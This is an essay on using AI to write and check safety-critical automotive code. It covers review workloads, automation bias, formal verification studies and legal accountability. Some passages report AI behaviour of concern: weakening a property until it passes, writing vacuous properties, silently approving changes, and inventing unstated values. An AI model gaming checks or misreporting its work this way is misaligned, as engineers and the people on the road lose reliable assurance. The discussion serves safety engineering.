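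Presenting the advice better may reduce both kinds of mistake. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light generated by three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

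Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to wrong advice.

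### Twenty-one minutes a change

Suppose the lane-keeping supplier's generator produces 900 changes a month, and a proper review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 675 hours, but the supplier has only two reviewers with 160 hours each. They can either spend about 21 minutes on each change or review 426 changes properly and leave 474 unread. Reviewing every change properly would take five reviewers working on nothing else.

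AI assistance may not make up for the missing hours. Tufano and colleagues found no time saving even when reviewers had a perfect list of faults. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 changes at a company where developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average. Faster tools might alter this, but if a company assumes that AI has halved the review time, it has removed one of the four conditions.

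The numbers in the example are realistic. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (catehstn, 2026) describes a team whose merged changes rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. The team relies on thousands of automated tests and on AI review agents. For each fix, an AI agent must temporarily break it and show that a named test then fails. This check would expose the gap in a lane-keeping test suite that used only positive torques, provided the agent broke the left-hand limit.

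People on the team still approve database changes, accept changes in how the product looks and try out each release. In November, they needed four urgent repairs to the live product, only one of them for a defect. That is an impressive record for a web application, where a fault usually becomes visible and the team can repair it within hours, but it is little evidence of how well the same checks would catch a steering fault that appears once in a million miles.

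Some developers no longer read code. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, handles only exceptions and questions of judgement, unless the code could endanger lives. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and proposes that several agents must agree before sign-off. It acknowledges that an unsure human will usually say so, while an AI reviewer may silently approve, and that a generator and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Kohli's panel showed that even unanimous models can be wrong.

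### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then expect people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice, so their skills decline. Yet they must take over in unusual situations, which require more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

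Code review depends on experience. A developer who has forgotten that a leftward torque is negative will look for the same mistake in other people's work. If the generator writes all the code, new reviewers may never learn to spot such mistakes. Ford had to bring back experienced engineers after the company lost their knowledge, and a supplier could lose such knowledge even if no one leaves.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so the study can't prove that the doctors lost skill.

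For programmers, the best evidence concerns learning. In a randomised experiment that Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic published in 2026, 52 developers used an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, and the others averaged 67%. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describe a similar loss of understanding. When they got stuck on code they no longer understood, one of the first things some did was ask a different AI model. Even when that solved the problem, they still didn't understand the code.

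The obvious precaution is to have reviewers regularly write some code and do some hazard analysis themselves, though nobody has established how much practice they need.

### Ways to organise the review

| Design | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | Faults that careful readers overlook | Experiments on small programs, in which readers missed roughly half |
| People read the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest | Most faults in changes that seem low-risk | No known trial on AI-written code |
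| Reviewers judge before they see the AI verdict | Faults that both miss, and doubts that reviewers later drop | Experiments on other decisions made with AI help |
| People review only the cases where AI tools disagree | Every fault that the tools both miss | No direct trial |
| The company plants known faults to measure reviewers | Weaknesses that the planted faults don't test | Common in experiments, but no known trial as a routine for AI-assisted engineering |

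Sampling by risk makes the best use of limited hours. If 300 of the supplier's 900 changes affect steering, reading them properly takes 225 hours. The remaining 95 hours are enough to read a random sample of 126 of the other 600 changes, or 21%. A faulty change among those 600 has about a one-in-five chance of reaching a reviewer and, if reviewers miss half the faults they read, about a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in the sample, then by the 3/n rule, probably no more than about 2.4% of the 600 contain a fault they would have recognised. The supplier also has to choose carefully who rates the risk, because if the generator does it, a change that it has misunderstood may never reach a reviewer.

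Asking reviewers to judge the work before they see the AI's assessment is the most direct defence against automation bias. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to engage with a task before seeing its answer, although this takes more effort. Tufano and colleagues suggest the same order for code review but didn't test it. Developers may resist this order. In a field experiment at the connected-car company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to see the AI's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

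Siddique makes a similar case for hazard analysis. An engineer who starts from an AI-generated list spends most of the time checking its entries, has trouble thinking outside its categories and may drop a concern that the AI didn't raise. Siddique models an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and an AI tool that would find 65%. If the engineer reviews the tool's list on a shortened schedule, the two together find only 68%. If the engineer works first and the tool then looks for gaps, they find about 90%. Siddique based these percentages on plausible illustrative values, not measurements. The order of work is easy to change, though, and the supplier could test both orders on an old project whose hazards it already knows.

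Reviewing only disagreements saves the most time but leaves the worst gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 faults, people who looked only at disagreements between two validators of the same kind would see the about 67 faults that only one validator caught, but not the about 64 that both missed. The traffic-light trial is the closest test of this idea, but its doctors reviewed every case and used the other models' ratings only as a guide. That is a safer way to use disagreement, provided reviewers don't stop reading when they see a green light.

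Planting faults is the only design in the table that lets the supplier measure how good its reviewers are. Airport security does the same by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The supplier would need to plant many faults to get a precise figure, because a reviewer who finds 10 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. It would also have to ensure that no planted fault could reach a car.

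The same method can test whether reviewers have the authority to refuse a change. If a reviewer refuses a change containing a planted fault shortly before a deadline, and a manager who doesn't know about the test approves it anyway, the supplier learns that its reviewers' refusals aren't binding.

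## What remains unchecked when people only set the requirements

The lane-keeping supplier doesn't have enough reviewers to read every change properly. It could stop having people review code and have them write down what the function must do and must never do. A conventional proof tool would then check the generated code against those requirements.

The case for letting AI write safety-critical code is strongest when a proof tool checks the code. The tool isn't a language model, so it shares no training with the generator, and a misleading comment in the code doesn't affect its result. It is also easier to qualify than a language model. Because a proof covers every input, the supplier doesn't have to estimate a miss rate for the proven property. People still decide which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable.

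### How a proof covers every case

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property. In the example of the one-sided torque limit, let r be the requested torque and m the torque sent to the steering motor. The requirement is that −3 ≤ m ≤ 3 for every possible r. The generator's code sets m to 3 if r is greater than 3, and to r otherwise.

A proof tool looks for any value of r that breaks the requirement, taking each branch of the code in turn:

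- If r is greater than 3, m is 3, which the requirement allows.
- Otherwise m equals r, which breaks the requirement whenever r is below −3.

The tool reports a counterexample, such as r = −5. Once the generator adds the missing limit, the code has three branches, none of which can produce a torque outside the range, and the proof is complete. Testing can't cover every input combination for a larger function. Three 16-bit inputs have about 280 trillion combinations, and testing them at a million a second would take nearly nine years.

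Engineers often write such requirements as a contract for each piece of code. The precondition is what is assumed to be true when the code starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. If the precondition is false when the code runs, the proof does not guarantee the postcondition.

Model checking suits questions about the order of events. Engineers describe a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and the tool explores every state the system can reach. Suppose the lane-keeping function can be steering, warning the driver or switched off, and the driver may or may not be holding the wheel. The requirement is that the function never switches off unless the driver is holding the wheel. The tool tries every possible sequence and finds this one:

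1. The driver lets go of the wheel while the function is steering.
2. The lane markings fade, and the function warns the driver.
3. Four seconds pass without a response, and the function switches off.

Nobody is steering now. The sequence shows the engineers what to change. For example, they could make the function stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

The main difficulty with model checking is that each added component multiplies the number of possible combinations of states. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Even so, the computer scientist Gerard Holzmann says model checking can be invaluable for finding subtle design errors in software that runs several tasks at once.

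### The FORGE experiments

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this arrangement with FORGE, their system for verifying AI-written Java. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote controllers for three robots under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from the verification tools, and repeated attempts without that feedback.

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Single attempts that passed | Runs with verifier feedback that passed | Runs without it that passed |
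|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

FORGE extracts a formal model from the Java code and gives it to three tools. Dafny checks each step against a contract. FDR4 searches the whole controller for deadlocks, where the controller can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal loops. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts are always true. When a check fails, FORGE turns the result into a specific correction, and Claude revises the code.

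A program passed only if it satisfied all three tools and a further audit for empty proofs. Wei and colleagues added the audit because an early version of FORGE had given the tools only the statement "true" to prove, and that proof always succeeds. With feedback, 12 of the 15 runs passed on the second attempt and the other three on the third. The automatic checks took about two to 15 minutes per run.

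In single attempts, all ten programs for the chemical robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a clash with a reserved word. Any developer would fix these minor errors. The runs without verifier feedback are more informative, because Claude could still see compiler errors and the results of structural checks. All 15 of those programs eventually passed every check Claude could see, yet each failed at least one verifier. Six failed only Dafny, and two failed only Isabelle.

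FORGE's proofs don't check the code directly against a human specification. They apply to a model extracted from the Java code, and Wei and colleagues haven't yet shown to a certification standard that the model means the same as the Java. FORGE also derives the Dafny contracts from the generated code, so if Claude wrote 30 metres where a requirement specified 3, the wrong number could appear in both the code and its contract. A separate check that links requirements to code finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones. A supplier should therefore have someone write the most important contracts without looking at the code.

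One AI model wrote all three programs, which are small robot controllers. Wei and colleagues wrote the 155 requirements themselves because the existing descriptions were too loose or in the wrong form. That is about one requirement for every 8 to 12 lines of Java, although some only specified details such as data types and constants. If a steering system needed the same level of detail, people who only set the requirements would still have a great deal to write and check.

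### UPPAAi

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connects Claude to UPPAAL, an established model checker for systems where timing matters. The user states a goal in ordinary language. Claude proposes a model and the properties to check, UPPAAL checks the model against them, and Claude explains any counterexample.

In one of the seven case studies, a conveyor belt had to push black boxes off and let red ones through. A single timer controlled when the machine pushed. If a second black box arrived before the machine had pushed the first, it reset the timer and the first box got through. Claude identified this as a possible fault, UPPAAL confirmed it, and giving each black box its own timer fixed it. In another case, Claude found two bugs in a lane-changing model that the researchers had repeatedly failed to fix in spare half-hours.

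UPPAAL also exposed Claude's mistakes. Claude predicted that removing a time limit from a well-known protocol would let two processes enter a restricted section at once. UPPAAL showed they still couldn't, but the system could now get stuck. For a network that sends messages on a fixed schedule, Claude predicted that one of 64 combinations of clock errors would cause a missed deadline. UPPAAL found a second. Each case study was a single session that the researchers judged themselves, so the case studies don't show how often the method works.

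UPPAAi gives the language model a larger role than FORGE does, because Claude may write the properties as well as the model. Dolog and colleagues warn that Claude could build the wrong model, weaken a property until it passes, or state a property that holds only because its condition never occurs. For instance, "the function slows down whenever it snows" holds in any model where it never snows. They recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. An engineer who removed the slowing-down step and saw the snow property still pass would know something was wrong.

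The result can depend on assumptions about the outside world. In the network study, one schedule tolerated clock errors of up to two time units if each device's clock was off by a steady amount. If every event could vary independently, UPPAAL reported missed deadlines even with perfect clocks. Someone who knows the hardware has to say which assumption is right.

### A slippery bend

Suppose the supplier's function controls speed as well as steering. One requirement covers bends with a radius of at least 250 metres. The function must hold the driver's chosen speed, up to 100 km/h, and turn the front wheels to the angle that matches the bend. A proof tool confirms that the code does this for every permitted speed and radius.

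A car on a bend needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, where v is its speed and R the radius. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a 250-metre bend requires about 3.1 m/s². The tyres have to supply it, and typical values for what they can supply depend heavily on the surface:

| Road surface | Sideways acceleration available | Needed | Does the code meet the requirement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
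| Dry asphalt | 7.8 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² | Yes | The car follows the lane |
| Wet asphalt | 4.9 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² | Yes | The car follows the lane |
| Packed snow | 2.0 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² | Yes | The car slides out of its lane |

On packed snow, the car can take this bend at no more than about 80 km/h. The code meets the requirement and the proof is correct, but the car still leaves its lane. A better proof tool wouldn't prevent this, because nobody included the road surface in the requirement.

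The engineers could add a requirement to slow down when grip is low. The function would then need an estimate of grip, and the proof would hold only if that estimate is accurate. If a sensor misclassifies black ice as wet asphalt, the car slides again. Each improvement to the requirements removes one danger but adds an assumption that someone has to test on a real road.

Real systems have failed in the same way. *What Went Wrong?* (Chapter 33, "Control") describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm measured pressure, as its specification required, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

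An assumption can also be true when engineers make it and become false later. In course slides on the 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, Easterbrook (2005) explains that its navigation software came from Ariane 4. Analysis for the older rocket had indicated that a number could not physically grow too large for its variable, and engineers had left out a safeguard to reduce the processor's workload. Ariane 5 veered off course 31 seconds after launch and began to break up two seconds later. A proof based on Ariane 4's limits would not have protected Ariane 5, even though it would have been sound for the older rocket.

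A useless design can also meet a requirement that is too narrow. In another UPPAAi case, an AI-assisted controller had to keep a storm-water pond from overflowing. Opening the outlet at random caused about as few overflows as the trained controller, but only because it left the pond nearly empty. Similarly, a lane-keeping function that never steers will always stay within its torque limit.

### How often requirements are at fault

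The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
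| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The often-cited 44% represents only about 15 incidents. HSE used the cases to teach readers about preventable failures, so they aren't a random sample. They are also old, since the 2003 edition of HSE's *Out of control* reused the 1995 analysis unchanged. HSE maintained that the findings still applied despite advances in technology.

In a 1993 study summarised in the blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Robyn Lutz examined 87 safety-related software errors from NASA's Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. Engineers had found all of them during integration and system testing. About half (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software did something other than what its requirements specified. The main cause of these and most other types of fault was a failure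 to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from this failure.

Formal verification could have caught some of these errors, because a proof tool can reveal that a developer has misunderstood a correctly stated requirement, though it can't reveal that a requirement is missing. Lutz also found that 73% of faults involving a wrong condition or limit were safety-related. The lane-keeping function's torque limit is one such limit.

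Lutz's sample covers two unusual spacecraft and only the errors that testing revealed before launch. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace and many of them in flight. In 40%, the software lacked code for the situation it met, a category that includes missing requirements. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

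Prokop's categories depend on judgement and hindsight. After an accident, it is easy to see that one more line of code would have prevented it. Prokop lists Ariane 5 as a programming error, but engineers omitted the safeguard because of an assumption about the rocket's flight, so another reviewer might blame the requirements. The public record also contains mostly dramatic failures, so the 40% figure isn't a rate for software in general.

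The three analyses count different things, and none covers AI-written code. In all three, a large share of dangerous faults originates before anyone writes the code, or in situations that the requirements don't cover. If generators and proof tools remove most coding errors, requirement faults will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if their number stays the same.

### AI tools for writing requirements

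Language models can help turn vague English into something a proof tool can use. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes REACT, a system outlined at NASA's Ames research centre. A language model takes a requirement and writes several possible meanings in restricted English, a simplified form in which each sentence has only one meaning. Formal tools then find situations in which the meanings differ, and an engineer accepts or rejects each situation.

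The requirement "The function must warn the driver when it switches off" could mean that the warning comes before the function switches off, at the same moment or shortly afterwards. REACT might show the engineer a timeline in which both happen at the tenth second. The engineer would reject it because the driver needs time to take the wheel, and that would rule out one meaning. Once only one meaning remained, other parts of REACT would translate it into formal logic, check for conflicts with other requirements and generate tests.

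This is a sensible use of human attention, because the engineer judges a concrete situation without having to read formal logic. But *Fighting AI with AI* presents a research idea without experimental results. REACT would also work only from the sentence it receives. If the requirement for the slippery bend doesn't mention the road surface, REACT's precise versions of it probably won't either. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) cautions that engineers can't take specifications from language models at face value, because a subtle flaw could undermine guarantees based on them.

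Companies have started to use AI on much larger sets of requirements. EconoTimes' *FORVIA and Raiqon Partner to Apply AI to Automotive Engineering* reports that the car parts supplier FORVIA is adapting an AI platform for projects with up to 15,000 technical requirements. The platform is meant to find inconsistencies and similar requirements, add missing links between requirements, and draw on assessments that engineers have already completed. A set of 15,000 requirements contains more than 112 million pairs, too many for people to compare by hand.

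Reusing old assessments is the riskiest of these tasks. Ariane 5's engineers also relied on an earlier analysis that was correct in its original setting. A reviewer should check that the speed, road and hardware assumed in the old assessment match those of the new project. FORVIA says automation will help its engineers focus on new requirements, but its announcement includes no figures for time saved or faults found.

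It is harder to know whether AI can tell if a requirement is right. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026) compared older language models with experienced engineers on standard quality measures, such as whether a requirement is clear and testable. One set of requirements was for a system that tracks surgical instruments in operating rooms. The models gave fast, consistent first assessments, especially of wording and structure, but experts were still needed for context and trade-offs. Levy and colleagues left correctness out of the automated assessment because checking it requires knowledge of the field.

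That omission doesn't prove that current models can't judge correctness. Claude easily recognised that Ji's sample car couldn't stop from 100 km/h in 10 metres. Engineers can sensibly ask an AI tool which kinds of weather, road or driver are missing from a set of requirements, ideally after making their own list. A useful suggestion takes little effort to investigate, but the list may still be incomplete if the tool suggests nothing.

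### Who validates the requirements

ISO 26262 requires a strictly independent review of the hazard analysis, and the supplier could extend that review to the requirements that follow from the analysis. The reviewer needs experience of real roads and the authority to refuse sign-off. Ford learned that AI needed the knowledge of the company's veteran employees as well as the design requirements.

One AI model should not draft the requirements, write the code and propose the properties to prove, because the same error about the hazard could appear in all three and the proof would still succeed. Prokop similarly argues that backup software meant to be different should start from different requirements and stay independent through verification. The lane-keeping supplier could have two people separately write requirements for the most serious hazards, then investigate every difference, such as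 a mention of snow in only one set.

Validation also has to continue after the requirements are finished. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) note that engineers of complex critical systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that requirements for physical systems that use machine learning may hold only in certain operating conditions. The supplier therefore needs winter tests, reports from drivers, and someone with time to turn near misses into new requirements.

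Some gaps will remain, so the design should limit the harm they can do. Holzmann advises against planning only for perfect software and recommends preventing a failure in one part from disabling others. On the slippery bend, a separate stability control system might brake individual wheels and keep the car on the road even though the lane-keeping requirements did not cover snow.

### Learning without building

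A developer who writes code by hand also tests the requirements along the way. For example, one requirement for the lane-keeping function leaves a deadline in seconds "TBD", so a developer has to ask someone for the number. A code generator may choose half a second instead, and the code will work in every test that doesn't depend on that value. FORGE partly addresses this with a final instruction for Claude to list any values it invented and anything it found ambiguous, which helps if Claude recognises that it has guessed.

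Lutz traced most safety-related interface faults, where software interacts wrongly with other parts of the system, to poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Lutz recommended more informal contact between teams. If the systems engineers give their requirements to a generator, there may be no developer to tell them how the hardware really behaves.

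In the longer term, engineers who never build or debug may lack the experience to understand why one sign error can defeat a torque limit, even if they know how to state the limit.

Formal tools could provide some of that experience. In one UPPAAi session, a newcomer to model checking changed a working protocol and saw which properties failed. Dolog and colleagues report that the newcomer learned more from breaking the model than from seeing it pass. The supplier could train people by having them remove a requirement, predict what will go wrong and compare their prediction with the tool's counterexample. This would teach them about dangers already in the model, but they would have to learn about black ice from test drives, accident reports and colleagues.

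The main reply to these worries is that engineers who no longer write code will have more time for requirements. This is a good argument because, in HSE's analysis, inadequate specification caused almost three times as many incidents as design and implementation, so shifting hours to specification could prevent more harm. Faster modelling would also let engineers explore more possibilities. Someone who can get a working model in an afternoon can ask what happens if the driver is asleep, the markings are wrong or the road is icy.

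But the supplier has to keep those hours for work on requirements. Stellantis wants to halve the time it takes to develop a vehicle, and other companies may also use the time saved to release products earlier. The engineers also need to keep working closely enough with the product to know what to ask. Polishing the wording of the 47 requirements would make the document tidier but would not add the missing requirement about snow.

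No published study appears to have tested whether engineers write better requirements once AI takes over the coding. The supplier could run a small trial by assigning an old project's hazard analysis to two teams, one that still builds and debugs part of the system and one that only writes requirements. Both would get the same number of hours. The supplier would then count how many of the dangerous conditions later discovered by drivers appear in each team's analysis.

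## Who is accountable when a fault passes every check

Suppose the left-hand torque fault reaches customers. The requirement limits steering torque to 3 newton-metres but doesn't mention direction. The generator's code limits only pulls to the right, and its tests use only positive torques. The AI validator reports no faults. An engineer with about 21 minutes for each change reads the validator's summary and signs, and the supplier's release board accepts the safety case. A carmaker installs the function in its cars. Two years later, one of them misclassifies a repair seam in the road as a lane marking and pulls left with 8 newton-metres. The driver can't hold the wheel, and the driver of an oncoming car dies.

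Several people and companies contributed to this death, but they aren't all accountable in the same sense. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment. Professional duty is what a person's role or licence requires. Moral responsibility means deserving blame. A company can owe compensation even when nobody did anything wrong, and an engineer can deserve blame without owing the family any money.

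| Who | Legal liability | Professional duty | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement writer | Unlikely to be personal | State the limit clearly enough to test | Small, because most engineers would apply the limit in both directions |
| Vendors of the generator and validator | Uncertain | Tell customers about known weaknesses | Greater if they exaggerated what the tools could do |
| Engineer who signed | Possible under negligence or criminal law | Approve only work there is good reason to think safe | Depends on the time, access and authority the company provided |
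| Release board | Usually falls on the company | Know what evidence the safety case rests on | Considerable if the board knew that nobody had read the code |
| Supplier and carmaker | Both owe the family compensation under EU rules | Organise the checks that the standards require | Depends on the decisions of the people who run them |

### Why the manufacturer pays

In Europe, the manufacturer is generally liable when a faulty product causes harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so their claim doesn't depend on whether a person, an AI tool or nobody read the code.

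The carmaker is liable for the car and the supplier for the defective component. The family can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Neither company can reduce what it owes by arguing that the driver of its car should have held the wheel more firmly, because that driver is a third party to the claim. A clause in a sales contract can't limit the family's rights. The directive applies to businesses such as manufacturers and importers, so the employed engineer who signed isn't liable under it. National negligence and criminal laws still apply.

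A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if the product passed every check. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The supplier couldn't use this defence for the torque fault, even though its own tools missed it, because a single test at minus 5 newton-metres would have revealed the fault. The defence might work for a fault that no known method could find, though EU countries may withhold it in some cases.

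If the carmaker wrote the requirement, the supplier has another possible defence, because a component maker isn't liable for a defect that is due to the design of the whole product or to the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence would probably fail here, because the carmaker never told anyone to leave leftward torque unlimited. It would be more persuasive if the carmaker had insisted on a limit that was too low for a real bend.

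Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including updates and the failure to provide safety updates. If the faulty torque limit had arrived in an update a year after the sale, the manufacturer would still be liable.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard to do from a wrecked car. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they don't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless they prove otherwise. The directive's preamble adds that claimants can show that proving their case is excessively difficult without explaining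 the AI system's particular characteristics.

These rules don't cover everything in safety-critical engineering. They exclude nuclear accidents that fall under international conventions, which generally make the plant operator liable.

### Whether the tool vendors pay

Suing the validator's vendor would be harder. The European Union treats AI developers as manufacturers, but the car companies' liability for components covers only things integrated into or connected to the product. The validator ran on the supplier's computers and was never part of the car. The generator's code ended up in the car, but the supplier turned it into working software and delivered it. Under the preamble, source code alone counts as information, not as a product.

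The family could argue that the validator was itself a defective product. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. The vendor could answer that it sold an aid to reviewers, with a known miss rate, and that the supplier's code caused the crash. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

The cost is therefore likely to stay with the supplier and the carmaker unless their contracts with the vendors assign it differently. The European Union's directive stops companies from limiting their liability to injured people, but not from dividing the cost among themselves. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover money from a small software company if its component is defective. A supplier that gives up its claims against an AI vendor leaves the vendor with less reason to reduce the tool's miss rate.

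### What compensation leaves unanswered

The family might be compensated without learning who decided that nobody would read the code. In a 1996 essay on accountability and computers, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum supported strict liability for some software but warned against confusing liability with accountability. Liability is based on the victim's loss, while accountability depends on how a person's actions relate to the outcome.

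Supporters of manufacturer liability can reply that the distinction matters less than it seems. A company that has to pay for every fatal defect has good reason to find out which decision caused it, and can do so more easily than a court. This argument is strong when faults appear often enough to affect the company's costs. It is weaker for a rare fault that kills someone years after release, when the manager who cut the review may have been promoted or left. It fails if the harm is more than the company can pay for, which is a particular concern with highly capable AI models.

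### Whether there is always someone to blame

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are usually responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

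The torque fault is a poor example of this gap. The code was finalized before release, and anyone who read the line could have worked out what it would do. The validator was less predictable, but the supplier could have known that even the best tools in recent tests missed more than a fifth of known faults. A manager can foresee that a tool will miss some faults without knowing which ones, and is therefore responsible for the decision to reassign the colleague who might have caught them.

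Matthias's argument is stronger if the supplier did nearly everything right. It might have measured the validator on thousands of realistic faults, kept independent tests and had a competent person read the code, and still released a fault that nobody knew how to look for. Perhaps no one would deserve blame, but the same is true of a failure caused by an undetectable crack in a steel shaft, which people would usually call an accident. In the lane-keeping case, somebody chose to let the AI verdict stand. That fits the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson's 2015 argument that whether a gap opens depends on how people choose to design and manage a technology, not on its complexity.

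### The engineer who signed

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, described a different danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The engineer who signed is an obvious person to hold accountable, because their name is on the record and dismissing one engineer is cheaper than changing how the company reviews code. But the engineer didn't set the workload or decide that the validator would replace a human reader.

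A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on the person closest to an accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The only individual prosecuted over the Boeing 737 MAX was a technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

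The Tempe operator did have some control, though, and looked away. Elish's warning about misplaced blame is not a reason to excuse everyone who works with automation. If the lane-keeping engineer could have refused to sign but let the board believe that someone had read the code, the signature was misleading. A meaningful review requires time, competence, access to the evidence and authority to refuse. As a rough test, the more of these the company withheld, the more of the blame belongs to the people who withheld them. Because automation bias affects even trained experts, a company that relied entirely on the engineer's vigilance can't treat a lapse as purely the engineer's fault.

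### Many hands and meaningful control

Every person in the lane-keeping case can point to another check. The requirement writer expected the tests to cover both directions, the vendor expected customers to review the results, and the board trusted the engineer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials.

Thompson rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group, and preferred to examine what each person did, knew and could have done. This is more work, but it avoids treating blame as a fixed amount, with each person's share shrinking as more people are involved. If three people could each have prevented a death with a few minutes' effort, each is answerable for not making that effort.

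On that approach, the manager who ended human code review without checking what would replace it probably deserves the most blame, because that decision affected every function and the engineer's lapse affected only one. Yet the manager may not appear in the safety records for the torque limit, because the company treated the decision as a staffing matter.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a way to prevent such problems during design. Their account of meaningful human control has two conditions:

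- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The steering function fails the tracking condition. Engineers limited the torque so that a driver could overpower the function, but in one direction its behavior did not reflect that purpose. The project also fails the tracing condition, because the board accepted responsibility without understanding the code and the engineer who could have understood it hadn't read it. Waymo's Safety Board comes closer to meeting the tracing condition because it is accountable for releases and has access to the technical experts.

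Meeting these conditions doesn't require a person to read every line of code. For this hazard, the supplier could add a separate circuit that cuts off excessive torque and make an engineer who understands the circuit responsible for it. AI tools could then write and check much of the remaining code without the driver's safety depending on whether they catch a missing minus sign.

The account is less clear about how much the responsible person has to understand. Nobody understands every part of a modern car. A company could give a director a short briefing, have the director accept responsibility, and then claim that it has met the tracing condition. If the director couldn't have recognised a dangerous release, the company would have created another moral crumple zone.

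### The duty of a licensed engineer

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer may seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to be involved from conception to completion, and says that reviewing finished documents is not enough. An engineer who first sees AI-written code at sign-off therefore wouldn't meet the NSPE's standard.

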